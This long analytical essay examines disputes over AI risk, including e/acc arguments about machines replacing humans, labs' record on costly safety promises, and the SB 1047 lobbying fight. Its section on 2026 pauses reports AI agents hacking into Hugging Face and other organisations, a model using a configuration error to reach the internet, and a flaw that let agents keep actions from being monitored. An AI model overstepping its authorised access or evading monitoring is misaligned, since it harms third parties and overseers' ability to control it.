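The founders of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, have a more basic disagreement with most people, over whether the future needs to belong to humans. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, two pseudonymous founders, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022), argue from thermodynamics that the universe favours forms of matter that are good at capturing energy and using it to copy themselves. They count life, intelligence and capitalism as examples, and say e/acc aims to follow this "will of the universe" towards larger and smarter civilisations. E/acc has "no particular allegiance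 to the biological substrate", and they expect people to look back on human-centred ethics much as we look back on the belief that the sun goes round the earth.

One reader replied with a story about a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer on the grounds that the universe would prefer to recycle the nutrients in her body. The reader is right that even if physics makes an outcome likely, somebody still has to explain why it would be good.

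It is less clear that e/acc's founders would accept human extinction. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* called that charge a smear. The commenter said that Jezos doesn't expect AI to kill everyone, because a world with less consciousness would be worth less, and that the two sides differ mainly over whether markets will keep AI aligned. That would make the dispute largely factual. But a civilisation of conscious machines could contain plenty of consciousness and no people. Someone who objects only to the loss of consciousness would have little reason to oppose that outcome, though most parents would strongly oppose it.

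Barnett points out that an AI which destroyed humanity would probably go on to build its own civilisation and spread through space. He calls this a "catastrophe of replacement" and says it would be an absolute disaster for the eight billion people alive today. But he doesn't think it would mean losing the 10²³ or more future lives that Bostrom described in *Astronomical Waste*, because other minds would live instead. In a 2024 post in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he described the preference for human values over AI values as largely arbitrary. He would be happy to give AIs some control of the future even if they didn't share his values, just as he would with human children.

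A reader of Barnett's 2026 essay answered that his own values wouldn't disappear when he died, and that he would prefer those 10²³ lives not to be full of torture. Barnett could agree with that and still think that machines deserve the future as much as we do. Two people could therefore agree on how likely machines are to replace us and what those machines would be like, but disagree about whether the replacement would be a further tragedy on top of the eight billion deaths or the arrival of a new generation.

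A disagreement over whether machines could acceptably replace human descendants differs from a clash of material interests because money can't settle it. A fine can change what a lab does, and a builder can share his profits, but no payment would persuade a mother that her grandchildren and an intelligent machine are interchangeable. Someone who sincerely believes they are interchangeable doesn't profit from that belief.

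### Accelerationists with money at stake

Marc Andreessen stands to profit from faster AI because he co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he writes "We have enemies" and lists among them the ideas of existential risk, tech ethics, and trust and safety, which he presents as parts of a sixty-year "mass demoralization campaign". Axios objected in *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) that the fraud trial of Sam Bankman-Fried, then under way, was showing what happens when a company ignores risk management.

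The manifesto mixes the two theories. Andreessen takes the mistake theorist's view when he says that his enemies are bad ideas, not bad people, and promises to explain to those who hold these ideas that their fears are unwarranted. But he also says that these people suffer from resentment, and that slowing AI down causes deaths that amount to "a form of murder", which is hard to reconcile with the belief that they only need an explanation.

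He cites the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated that innovators keep only about 2% of the value their technology creates and the rest goes to everyone else. This could answer the example of the builder and the bystander, since on this view the public gains the most from AI and should be at least as keen on it as the investors are.

But the public's share is divided among far more people. Suppose AI creates $10 trillion of value, and 2% of it goes to 10,000 founders, employees and investors. They get $20 million each. The other 98%, divided among eight billion people, comes to about $1,200 each. A disaster would kill investors and bystanders alike, so they risk the same loss for very different gains. Nordhaus's estimate is a good reason to want new technology in general, but it doesn't show that the people who fund it will choose the same level of risk as everyone else would.

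Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* gives the bluntest material explanation, calling both effective altruism and effective accelerationism a thin philosophical veneer on Silicon Valley's usual impulses. That may be unfair to Andreessen, whose manifesto makes the same case for nuclear power and population growth as it does for AI. He seems to have a general outlook that would naturally lead someone to become a technology investor. Political spending by him and other accelerationists is better evidence of their interests than their manifestos.

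Bostrom's model also implies that the heads of frontier labs should be more patient than the average person, because they are mostly rich, healthy and some way from old age. He mentions that people who take part in a successful launch might gain disproportionate "profits and glory", but leaves that outside the paper's scope. If the lab heads are in a hurry, something he left out must explain it. They may expect the profits and glory, fear that a rival will get there first, think the risk is low, or want to save people who are worse off than they are.

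### Whose utopia?

Besides disagreeing about how much risk to take and who should benefit, people disagree about what a good future would be like. Thane Ruthenis objected that one group's utopia could be a nightmare for others. He accepted that nearly everyone wants to avoid extinction and could cooperate to prevent it, but he didn't think they could cooperate on building a superintelligence to bring about utopia, because humanity has nobody it can trust with the job. He would trust himself and a few people he knows, but he doubted that the people of Indonesia would trust them too. He thought a vote wouldn't solve the problem either, because politicians and officials would mangle what people wanted before anyone could put it into a machine. He preferred to ban the technology and improve human intelligence gradually by other means, so that people could negotiate their differences along the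 way.

Some people hope to leave such questions until later. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers this as an objection to its own case for preparing early. The objection is that if a superintelligence is aligned, it can help us solve the remaining problems, and if it isn't, we won't survive to face them. This is sensible for problems that need only intelligence, such as curing a disease. It works less well for a dispute over whose values should shape the future, because somebody has to decide whom the superintelligence will obey before it can give any advice.

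A 2025 essay compares human progress to sewing a patchwork quilt, and disputes that people's values would converge if everyone thought clearly enough. It contrasts this view with that of an astronomer, who looks for one true answer. In the discussion of the essay, one of its authors added that AI researchers often say they want machines to share human goals, but slip into treating this as a search for an objective morality, partly because they see disagreement as error. The author used musical taste to illustrate how values form. Someone who grows up hearing rock at home and goes to concerts with friends comes to think of herself as a person who likes rock. She hasn't made a mistake that a lover of classical music could correct. Her taste might still change if she lived somewhere else, so a difference in values needn't be permanent.

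A commenter thought the essay had misjudged the people it criticised. In the commenter's view, most researchers who fear extinction aren't looking for an objective morality. They would settle for an AI that doesn't kill everyone, and they doubt that anyone knows how to build even that. The commenter has a point, since lovers of rock and classical music can both want such an AI even if they agree on nothing else. The quilt metaphor is more relevant to what happens if researchers succeed in building one.

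For that stage, the essay recommends strengthening the customs and institutions that let communities with different values live side by side. These arrangements usually work only if no community is strong enough to impose its way of life on all the others. A superintelligence that obeyed only one community might give it that power, and the labs are competing partly over which community that will be.

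## Have AI companies kept safety promises that cost them?

Thane Ruthenis challenged readers of his account of frontier labs to name a real sacrifice that a lab had made for safety in the past four years. He ruled out anything that ended up improving the lab's products or image, and anything too small for its leaders to care about. The only candidate he could think of was Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which hadn't ended when he wrote.

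One reader answered that whenever an AI company promises to do something expensive for safety later, it backs out when the time comes. The only exception the reader could recall was Demis Hassabis, who turned down higher offers for DeepMind and sold it to Google, which had agreed to set up an ethics board. The reader thought Google failed to keep its side of the deal, though Hassabis had kept his.

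### What a costly promise can reveal

Anyone who runs a frontier lab can say that safety comes first, whether or not he means it. A costly signal is better evidence, but only if the cost falls within a certain range. Let *r* be what any lab gains from looking careful, such as loyal staff and friendlier regulators. Let *s* be the extra value that a sincere lab places on safety itself, and *c* the cost of some precaution. An insincere lab takes the precaution if *c* is less than *r*, and a sincere lab takes it if *c* is less than *r* + *s*. Outsiders can therefore tell the two apart only when

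*r* < *c* < *r* + *s*.

Suppose looking careful is worth $300 million to any lab, and a sincere lab would pay another $2 billion for the safety itself. Both will publish a safety report that costs $10 million. Only the sincere lab will accept a delay that costs $1 billion, and neither will give up $5 billion. (These figures are invented, and outsiders rarely know the real ones.)

Leo Gao, the OpenAI researcher who defended safety work at labs, made a point that helps with *c*. He thinks the people who build new models don't mind much if a safety team takes 5% of the company's computing power, but hate it when a safety review holds up a release. A critic replied that a company whose safety teams never delay anything is getting good publicity while giving up little. Gao disagreed, but if he is right about what model builders mind, delaying a release for safety is better evidence of a company's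 sincerity than giving computing power to a safety team.

Promises are harder to interpret than single actions. A lab may break one because it has learned something. For example, if its leaders come to believe that pausing would put a less careful rival in the lead, *s* is negative for a pause, and a sincere lab will keep building. A lab may also keep a promise to protect its reputation, or so that its lawyers can show a court that it followed its own rules.

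Motivated reasoning makes the test even harder, because leaders who sincerely believe what suits them will willingly make moderate sacrifices and then find honest-seeming reasons to avoid large ones. It may help to look at whether a lab tightens or loosens its promises when it revises them. People who are simply learning should sometimes discover that an old promise was too weak. If nearly every revision makes the promises easier to keep, motivated reasoning becomes more likely, although a lab that started with very strict promises could honestly loosen most of them.

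### OpenAI's profits, computers and board

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit, so that the need to make money wouldn't decide how it used AI. In 2019 it set up a company that could take investment, but the nonprofit controlled the company and capped what investors could earn. The first investors could make at most 100 times their money, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. Promising this cap required little sacrifice in 2019, when returns that large seemed unlikely.

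By 2025, keeping its promise to cap investors' returns could have cost OpenAI billions in funding. A $40 billion round led by SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of the year. In October 2025, OpenAI completed a recapitalisation that removed the cap and gave investors ordinary shares. Its nonprofit kept about 26% of the company and the right to appoint its directors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said the cap made sense when it looked as though one project might dominate AI, but not in a world with many strong companies.

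The situation really had changed, which is the kind of reason a mistake theorist would look for. But Altman's explanation is weak, because the cap only mattered if OpenAI made enormous profits, and strong competition makes those less likely. Investors who believed him shouldn't have minded the cap very much. Ruthenis's model predicts that a lab will drop a limit on profit once it gets in the way of raising money, as OpenAI did. Altman may still have believed his explanation, since a chief executive who needs $20 billion has a strong incentive to find it convincing.

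OpenAI made one concession in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. It dropped the part of its December 2024 restructuring plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the company. Both officials could have opposed the restructuring in court, so the concession is better evidence that pressure works than that OpenAI wanted the nonprofit to keep control.

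OpenAI made the second promise in July 2023, when it created its Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The team would get 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team that month. Fortune reported that the team never received the 20% and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests.

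The promise was smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fixed quantity of computing power. If OpenAI's total tripled every year, that quantity would make up less than 1% of the total by mid-2026. Gao thought that even a purely selfish OpenAI would have done better to promise less or keep its word, because the bad publicity from breaking the promise hurt it more than making the promise had helped. He blamed the fight over the board, in which Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman and then lost his influence. Managers may also have underestimated how many chips they would need to run ChatGPT, and the people who made each refusal may have seen it as a temporary exception. The broken promise is therefore a poor example of a lab coldly maximising its power.

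The third promise was that somebody could overrule the chief executive. In June 2023 Altman told an interviewer that the board could fire him and that he thought this was important. In November, after the board fired him, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Three of the four directors who had voted to fire him lost their seats when he returned.

The directors risked their positions and perhaps the whole company when they removed Altman, but it is unclear whether they acted for the sake of safety. Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for a few days before Altman returned, said the board hadn't removed him over any specific disagreement about safety. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

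The board explained so little that firing Altman looked like a blunder, which probably gave many employees a reason besides their shares to want him back. Whatever the employees' motives, the board's power, which OpenAI had described as a safeguard, failed the first time anyone used it against the company's commercial interests.

### Anthropic's second-best models

Anthropic has a better early record. It trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and it soon became one of the fastest-growing products in history. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023 and said the gap between Claude and publicly available systems had narrowed.

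In October 2023 Toner and two colleagues published a paper on costly signals in AI that used this delay as an example and compared it favourably with OpenAI's release of ChatGPT. Altman complained to her about the paper, and the quarrel added to the tension that ended in his dismissal.

The delay probably cost Anthropic a great deal of money. But how much it shows about the company's commitment to safety depends on what the company expected to lose, and in 2022 even OpenAI didn't foresee how popular a chatbot would be. Waiting also had advantages for Anthropic, which was a small company that would have struggled to serve millions of users and wanted to recruit people who disliked OpenAI's haste. Anthropic deserves some credit for the delay, though less than the lost revenue suggests.

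Some people who talked to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, came away believing that the company would never release the world's most capable model. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, understood this to be its policy. The writer Gwern Branwen talked to Amodei in October 2022 and got the impression that Anthropic would build frontier models for research but release only the second-best. In public, Amodei said in March 2023 that labs shouldn't race ahead or try to build much bigger models than everyone else. A year later Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it said outperformed competing models.

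Raymond Arnold, who helps run LessWrong, asked several Anthropic employees about this. Some told him that staying behind the frontier had been a general priority for a while but never a commitment. Another reader remembered an employee saying that the plan was to stay 18 or 24 months behind, which the employee later denied. Arnold suggested that Moskovitz and Gwern might have read too much into Amodei's words, or that Amodei might have expressed himself badly, changed his mind, deliberately reassured an investor without committing himself, lied, or deceived himself.

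Two people heard the same thing, so a simple misunderstanding is less likely, though an investor who wanted to fund a cautious lab may have heard what he hoped to hear. Releasing only second-best models would also have made it much harder to raise money for the next model, which gave Amodei a reason both to change his mind and not to announce it. Nobody wrote the promise down, so there is no way to settle which of the six is right.

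### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's most important written promise, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, first published in 2023, was to stop training more capable models if it couldn't make them safe enough. It then kept some of the policy's less demanding commitments. In May 2025, for example, it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter security and stronger safeguards, although it hadn't established that the model was dangerous enough to require them.

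On 24 February 2026 a new version of the policy took effect without the pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told Time that stopping wouldn't help anyone while others carried on. The company also said that it had hoped its example would encourage regulation, but that this had mostly not happened, and that tests for dangerous abilities had given less clear results than it expected.

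These are good reasons for someone who expects every other lab to keep going. In the earlier example of two labs that agree on every number, a lab that waits alone does worse than one that races. Anthropic may have overestimated governments and the science of testing in 2023 and then honestly corrected itself. It had also given some warning, because the 2024 version allowed it to relax its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous level without equivalent ones.

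But a promise to stop matters most when rivals don't stop, and Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had rivals. If it had meant to pause only when it was safely ahead, it could have said so then, when the pledge was helping it attract cautious employees and win donors' trust. Ruthenis predicted this pattern. Motivated reasoning would produce it too, since it is very convenient for an AI company to believe that the world is safer when that company leads.

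Anthropic openly withdrew its promise to pause, and nobody has shown that the conditions for a pause had already been met. That is better than secretly breaking the promise, but the difference may not matter much to an employee who took the job because of it.

### The Pentagon's demand

On the day the new policy took effect, Amodei met Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the chronology from a later court opinion. Anthropic had already loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth wanted a contract that allowed all lawful uses. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree, and the company refused on 26 February.

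In March Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, which barred military contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026) says this power is normally used only against foreign adversaries, and reports that the sanction put a $200 million contract at risk. OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's move against Anthropic, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

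Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had designated it a supply chain risk under two different laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one designation as retaliation for the company's public criticism. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other 2–1. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a summary of both rulings by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, notes that the government needed to win only one of the cases. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case it lost, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it.

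Ruthenis expected Anthropic to give in, either at once or gradually, unless the government compelled it by law or destroyed it. He thought that if the law compelled it, a few employees would quit and most would stay. None of this has happened so far. The outcome looks much more like his second condition for thinking better of the company, which was that it lose the partnership at great cost and remain a frontier lab.

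Anthropic has survived. It raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, more than any company had raised in a listing before, according to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has called Anthropic a supply chain risk and has also acknowledged that one of its models, Mythos, is unusually good at finding security flaws. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported that he called the company a supply chain risk again on television the day after the listing.

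It is harder to say how large the cost was. The $200 million contract is about a quarter of 1% of what Anthropic raised in November. The company says it has lost billions of dollars in business, but it was asking judges for help, which gave it a reason to choose a high figure. An appeals court did accept in April that the company would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

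The risk that Amodei could see in February matters most. The day after he refused, Hegseth announced that nobody who did business with the military could do business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this covered the companies that own Anthropic's data centres. The formal order that followed was narrower, but a lab that only wanted power would have had good reason to avoid that risk.

The two courts disagree about why the government acted against Anthropic. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that, in the appeals court's view, the Pentagon acted because the company rejected a contract term. If so, Anthropic's loss followed directly from keeping the two limits. If Judge Lin is right that the government was punishing public criticism, Anthropic might have lost less by refusing quietly.

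One of Ruthenis's readers suggested a more cynical explanation, that refusing protected Anthropic's power. If the company had given in, the government could have used the same threat to control its later, more powerful models. The refusal also pleased Anthropic's staff and many of its customers. Amodei's stated reason rested partly on a factual claim, that today's AI isn't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. But better evidence about reliability wouldn't have ended the dispute, because the Pentagon objected to a supplier setting any limits on lawful use.

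The limits were narrow. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the military used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. Anthropic had never promised to keep Claude out of war, so this use did not break a promise.

Ruthenis's second condition seems to have been met, unless "great cost" means something close to ruin. A weaker form of his model could still be true. In one week Anthropic refused a demand at the risk of losing a customer and perhaps much more, and dropped a promise that might have kept it from staying at the frontier. A lab could have real principles and still be unwilling to give up its place at the frontier for them.

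### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August, gives two reasons for slowing down: this incident and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in the company's safety policy. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and moved resources to safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*.

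In September, OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Late that month, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

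Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. In August it said it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI had promised to protect models at the Critical level even while developing them, so its August pause at least partly kept a promise. The company also gave up weeks of training time while its competitors carried on, which Gao says labs hate doing. The pause is evidence against the view that labs never slow down for safety.

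The simplest explanation is that the pauses were good for business. An agent that breaks into other people's computers exposes its maker to lawsuits, and customers don't want one that goes beyond its instructions. During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October. Neither pause came near three months, the delay to a flagship model that might count as expensive. If GPT-6.1 Astra is still unreleased in January 2027, its delay will pass that threshold, but OpenAI would also have a commercial reason to hold it back, because the model would be defective as well as dangerous.

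Events in 2026 still give mistake theory some support. Engineers who had trusted their containment saw it fail, then stopped and fixed it. Labs seem to respond much faster to a demonstration than to an argument, as Hinton and Bengio did. Motivated reasoning could also explain this, since even a biased person changes course when the evidence is strong enough. The two explanations differ over what happens once the evidence becomes ambiguous again, because a biased lab will then restart too soon.

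It is too early to know whether OpenAI has kept such promises. On 22 October, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research described weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. Agents could have used one weakness to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed every flaw affecting the safeguards on its products, but they hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Letting outsiders publish such findings is also a modest sacrifice. It would be stronger evidence if a lab delayed a well-behaved and popular model because its researchers couldn't rule out a hidden danger.

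### The case against trusting Anthropic

Mikhail Samin, who campaigns on AI risk, argued in November 2025 that Anthropic was untrustworthy and that its employees should stop treating it as an exception among AI companies. His case includes the assurances about the frontier and a long complaint about lobbying. The company later dropped the pledge to pause, which many of his readers probably took as confirmation.

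Some of his evidence is about earlier and less visible changes to the same safety policy. In 2023 Anthropic promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause, and it later removed that promise without announcing the change. It also removed a promise to define the tests for each new level of danger before training models at the level below. A week before releasing Claude Opus 4, it decided that the model's security standard didn't have to cover theft by employees with access to the systems that handle the model.

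Samin also describes severance agreements that prohibited departing employees from criticising Anthropic or revealing that they had agreed not to. OpenAI abandoned a similar practice in May 2024 after it became public. Anthropic addressed its own only in July, when Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said publicly that such agreements existed. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that people who had signed could say so and that he regretted that some agreements had been unclear about this. Neel Nanda said the agreement he signed had stated very explicitly that he couldn't discuss it.

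The agreements are the hardest part of the case to explain as honest learning. Competition or a surprising experiment might justify a new safety policy, but no discovery about AI explains why a former employee had to keep such a clause secret. Anthropic lost little by releasing people from them, but it waited until somebody exposed the agreements.

Samin's broadest criticism concerns what Anthropic would do if AI proved very hard to control. In 2023 the company said it would act as though AI might be that hard to control until it had enough evidence otherwise, and would sound the alarm if it was. In July 2025 Amodei said he saw "absolutely no evidence" that people would be unable to control the technology. Samin found no account of what evidence would make the company call for a halt.

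He asked employees to consider how likely all of this would be if their leaders cared more about winning than about safety. The strength of this evidence depends on whether the incidents are independent. Suppose each of six incidents is 1.5 times as likely under untrustworthy leaders as under trustworthy ones. If they are independent, together they multiply the odds that the leaders are untrustworthy by 1.5⁶, or about 11, which would raise an undecided employee's probability from 50% to 92%. But if a single honest change of strategy led to all six, they count as one piece of evidence and raise it only to 60%.

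Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works on alignment at Anthropic, said that Samin's sources were unreliable and that he had a lot of non-public information supporting the opposite conclusion. One reader pointed out that outsiders can't evaluate evidence they aren't allowed to see. Hatfield-Dodds also said he had written down conditions under which he would resign, including a severe or wilful violation of the company's safety policy, misleading the public about it, and abolishing the Long-Term Benefit Trust without a good replacement. The trust appoints some of the company's directors and has no financial stake in the company. Writing such conditions in advance is a sensible defence against motivated reasoning. But after the February change, Arnold asked him what could count as a violation if Anthropic can rewrite the policy whenever it becomes too burdensome.

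Richard Ngo, who used to work at OpenAI, thought Samin was trying more to lower trust in Anthropic than to understand it. He wrote that "untrustworthy" means little unless the critic says whether the comparison is with other labs, companies in general or some definite standard. He added that lab leaders sometimes have to change their minds and that outsiders underestimate how much they have to deal with at once. He disclosed that about two-thirds of his wealth was in OpenAI shares. When Samin asked for a specific claim that was unfair, Ngo answered that he often couldn't tell what Samin knew from what Samin had inferred, and gave several examples. Samin withdrew one quotation after learning that it was only someone's recollection of a conversation.

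An OpenAI employee said he was glad that Anthropic, a competitor, existed and thought much of the criticism of both companies was naive. He wrote that all the labs had changed their views as the field developed, and that OpenAI had once expected never to have more than 200 employees. A reader suspected that the real disagreement was about how likely a catastrophe is. Compromises that are reasonable if the danger is small are unacceptable if it is large, so people who agree on every fact about Anthropic's conduct can still judge it very differently.

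A safety researcher took a position between the two camps. He thought Anthropic's leaders had been either dishonest or careless when they predicted they wouldn't advance the frontier, but he also thought advancing it had probably been good for the world. On this view, nobody should take the company's statements at face value, even if its decisions turn out well.

Another commenter found it very implausible that Anthropic's leaders were knowingly deceiving their staff, because the company employs so many people who quit OpenAI in protest over such things. The commenter thought it much more likely that well-meaning leaders had biased beliefs about what was good for their mission, or described events selectively without feeling they were deceiving anyone. Samin replied that this was closer to his own view than the idea of a deliberate plot. If both are right, employees can't protect themselves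 just by judging whether their leaders are sincere, and they need outsiders to check the reasons the company gives them.

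## What the fights over AI regulation reveal about motives

A law can let outsiders check a lab's reasons, so how a lab responds to a proposed law is another test of its motives. Companies, investors and politicians have fought over several such laws since 2024, and many of their letters, amendments and donations are public.

Mistake theory predicts that opponents of a bill will soften once its author explains a clause they misread or fixes a real flaw they found. Conflict theory predicts that positions will depend on who bears the burden, so the firms that would pay for a bill will oppose it however well its author explains it. Motivated reasoning predicts that an opponent will drop an objection once someone answers it, sincerely find another, and stay opposed.

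Amendments make these explanations hard to tell apart, because deleting a vague clause usually makes a bill both clearer and cheaper to comply with. Amendments that correct a misunderstanding but barely change costs are more informative, as are firms that would bear similar costs but take different sides. California's SB 1047, a fiercely contested AI safety bill from 2024, provides examples of both.

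### SB 1047 and its opponents

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) summarises the final version, which covered models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train, or more than $10 million to fine-tune (to adapt by further training). Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, such as a weapon causing mass deaths or a cyberattack doing more than $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure. Each developer would also have had to write and follow a safety and security protocol, publish a redacted copy of it, hire an outside auditor every year, and be able to shut down every copy of the model under its control.

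Earlier drafts would also have created a state agency, the Frontier Model Division, to oversee developers, and let the attorney general sue over negligent safety work before it had harmed anyone.

The state senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May. That summer, Wiener told Fortune (2024) that he hadn't appreciated "how toxic the division is" between the AI safety experts and the venture capitalists fighting over the bill.

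In July, Anthropic (2024) wrote to the California Assembly that it couldn't support the bill as it stood, but would if legislators made all the changes it proposed. It mainly objected that the state would enforce standards before anyone knew which precautions worked. Anthropic's leaders had spent months drafting their own safety policy, and the first time they applied it to a product they found many ambiguities. They wanted the state to make companies publish a safety protocol and tell the truth about it, without dictating what was in it. If a catastrophe happened, a court would consider the protocol's quality when deciding whether the company was liable. Anthropic also asked legislators to drop the new agency and to give companies 15 days instead of 72 hours to report a safety incident.

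Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), had investments in nearly 100 AI companies. It set up a campaign website with a form letter for voters to send to their representatives, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. In an August letter to Wiener, a16z (2024) argued that the bill would reach startups, expose their founders to criminal charges and favour closed models over open-source ones, which anybody can download and modify. The firm also called the bill unconstitutional because it would burden trade between states.

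OpenAI (2024) wrote on 21 August that it shared the bill's aims but that the federal government should regulate frontier models. It warned that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and that engineers might leave California. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reported Wiener's reply that the company hadn't criticised a single provision of the bill.

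His reply was slightly unfair, because OpenAI did object to giving state agencies responsibility for chemical and nuclear risks. But a company that sincerely wants federal rules instead of state ones should be able to name a federal rule it would accept. The bills in Congress that OpenAI said it supported would have backed a federal AI safety institute, given researchers access to shared computing resources, and paid for AI education. None of them would have imposed requirements on OpenAI like those in SB 1047.

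In a letter to the governor on the same day, Anthropic (2024) agreed that the federal government might in theory handle such risks best. But it expected serious misuse to become possible in as little as one to three years and doubted that Congress would act in time. The two companies disagreed on a factual question about Congress, and Anthropic's forecast has so far been more accurate.

### False claims on both sides

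Y Combinator, which funds and trains startups, claimed that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software." In July, Wiener explained in his *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024) that developers had to submit some documents under penalty of perjury, which requires knowingly lying. A month later, a16z conceded that he was "generally correct" about the law and moved to a narrower objection, that company officers would have to swear to vague predictions.

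The narrower objection was reasonable. In Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*, an opponent named Lengerich said that perjury makes sense for statements about the past, but that it is hard to prove anyone wrong about the future risks of a general-purpose technology. Still, an overzealous prosecutor is a much smaller danger than prison for an honest mistake, which Y Combinator had told founders to fear.

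Other critics said that developers would have to prove that no possible use of their models could cause a catastrophe, although the draft required "reasonable assurance" and explicitly not certainty. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, warned that the shutdown requirement would kill open-source AI, since developers can't switch off copies that other people have downloaded. Wiener had already amended the bill to deal with this, though Brookings concedes that the wording still left some doubt.

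The most widespread false claim was that the bill applied directly to startups. Wiener had limited it to models that cost over $100 million to train. The firm a16z answered that many startups had raised more than that from investors, but the limit applied to the cost of training a single model. It also said that at least three existing models exceeded one of the bill's computing thresholds, but it was comparing the computing power used to train entire models with the threshold for fine-tuning a model the bill already covered. The threshold for training was more than three times as high, and according to Wiener no publicly released model had reached it.

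It is hard to believe that a firm with good lawyers made all these errors innocently, especially after Wiener had corrected some of them. But Wiener, who wrote the bill, also described it as milder than it was. In his July letter, he told a16z that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its duties and a catastrophe followed. Three weeks later, Anthropic wrote that the state could seek large penalties even if nobody had been harmed, and Brookings agrees that this was the case until the August amendments. Anyone who takes a16z's errors as proof of lying should suspect Wiener as well.

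### Who moved when the bill changed

In August, legislators replaced the perjury penalty with civil liability and "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", an older and better understood legal standard. They removed the Frontier Model Division but gave some of its powers to another agency. They also barred the attorney general from suing for damages unless a catastrophe had happened or was imminent.

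In July, Anthropic had promised to support the bill only if it got every change it had asked for. It judged the new version to be about halfway between the old bill and the one it wanted, but told the governor that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it wasn't certain. Others hardly changed their positions. On 19 August, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) welcomed the changes but still saw substantial problems. On 12 September, the National Venture Capital Association, or NVCA (2024), asked the governor to veto the bill.

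| | Would SB 1047 have applied to them? | Before the August amendments | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Would support it with changes | Mildly in favour |
| OpenAI | Yes | In talks with Wiener's staff | Opposed |
| Venture capital firms | Only through companies they fund | a16z opposed | NVCA asked for a veto |
| House Science Committee Democrats | No | Opposed | Opposed |

The amendment removing the perjury penalty is the closest example of a pure clarification. Prosecutors rarely charge anyone with perjury and win even less often, so Brookings thinks the change may not have made much difference in practice. But it removed the opponents' most frightening argument. If that argument had been the reason for their opposition, some of them should have dropped it, but the venture capitalists' trade association remained opposed. This is evidence against the simple version of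 mistake theory.

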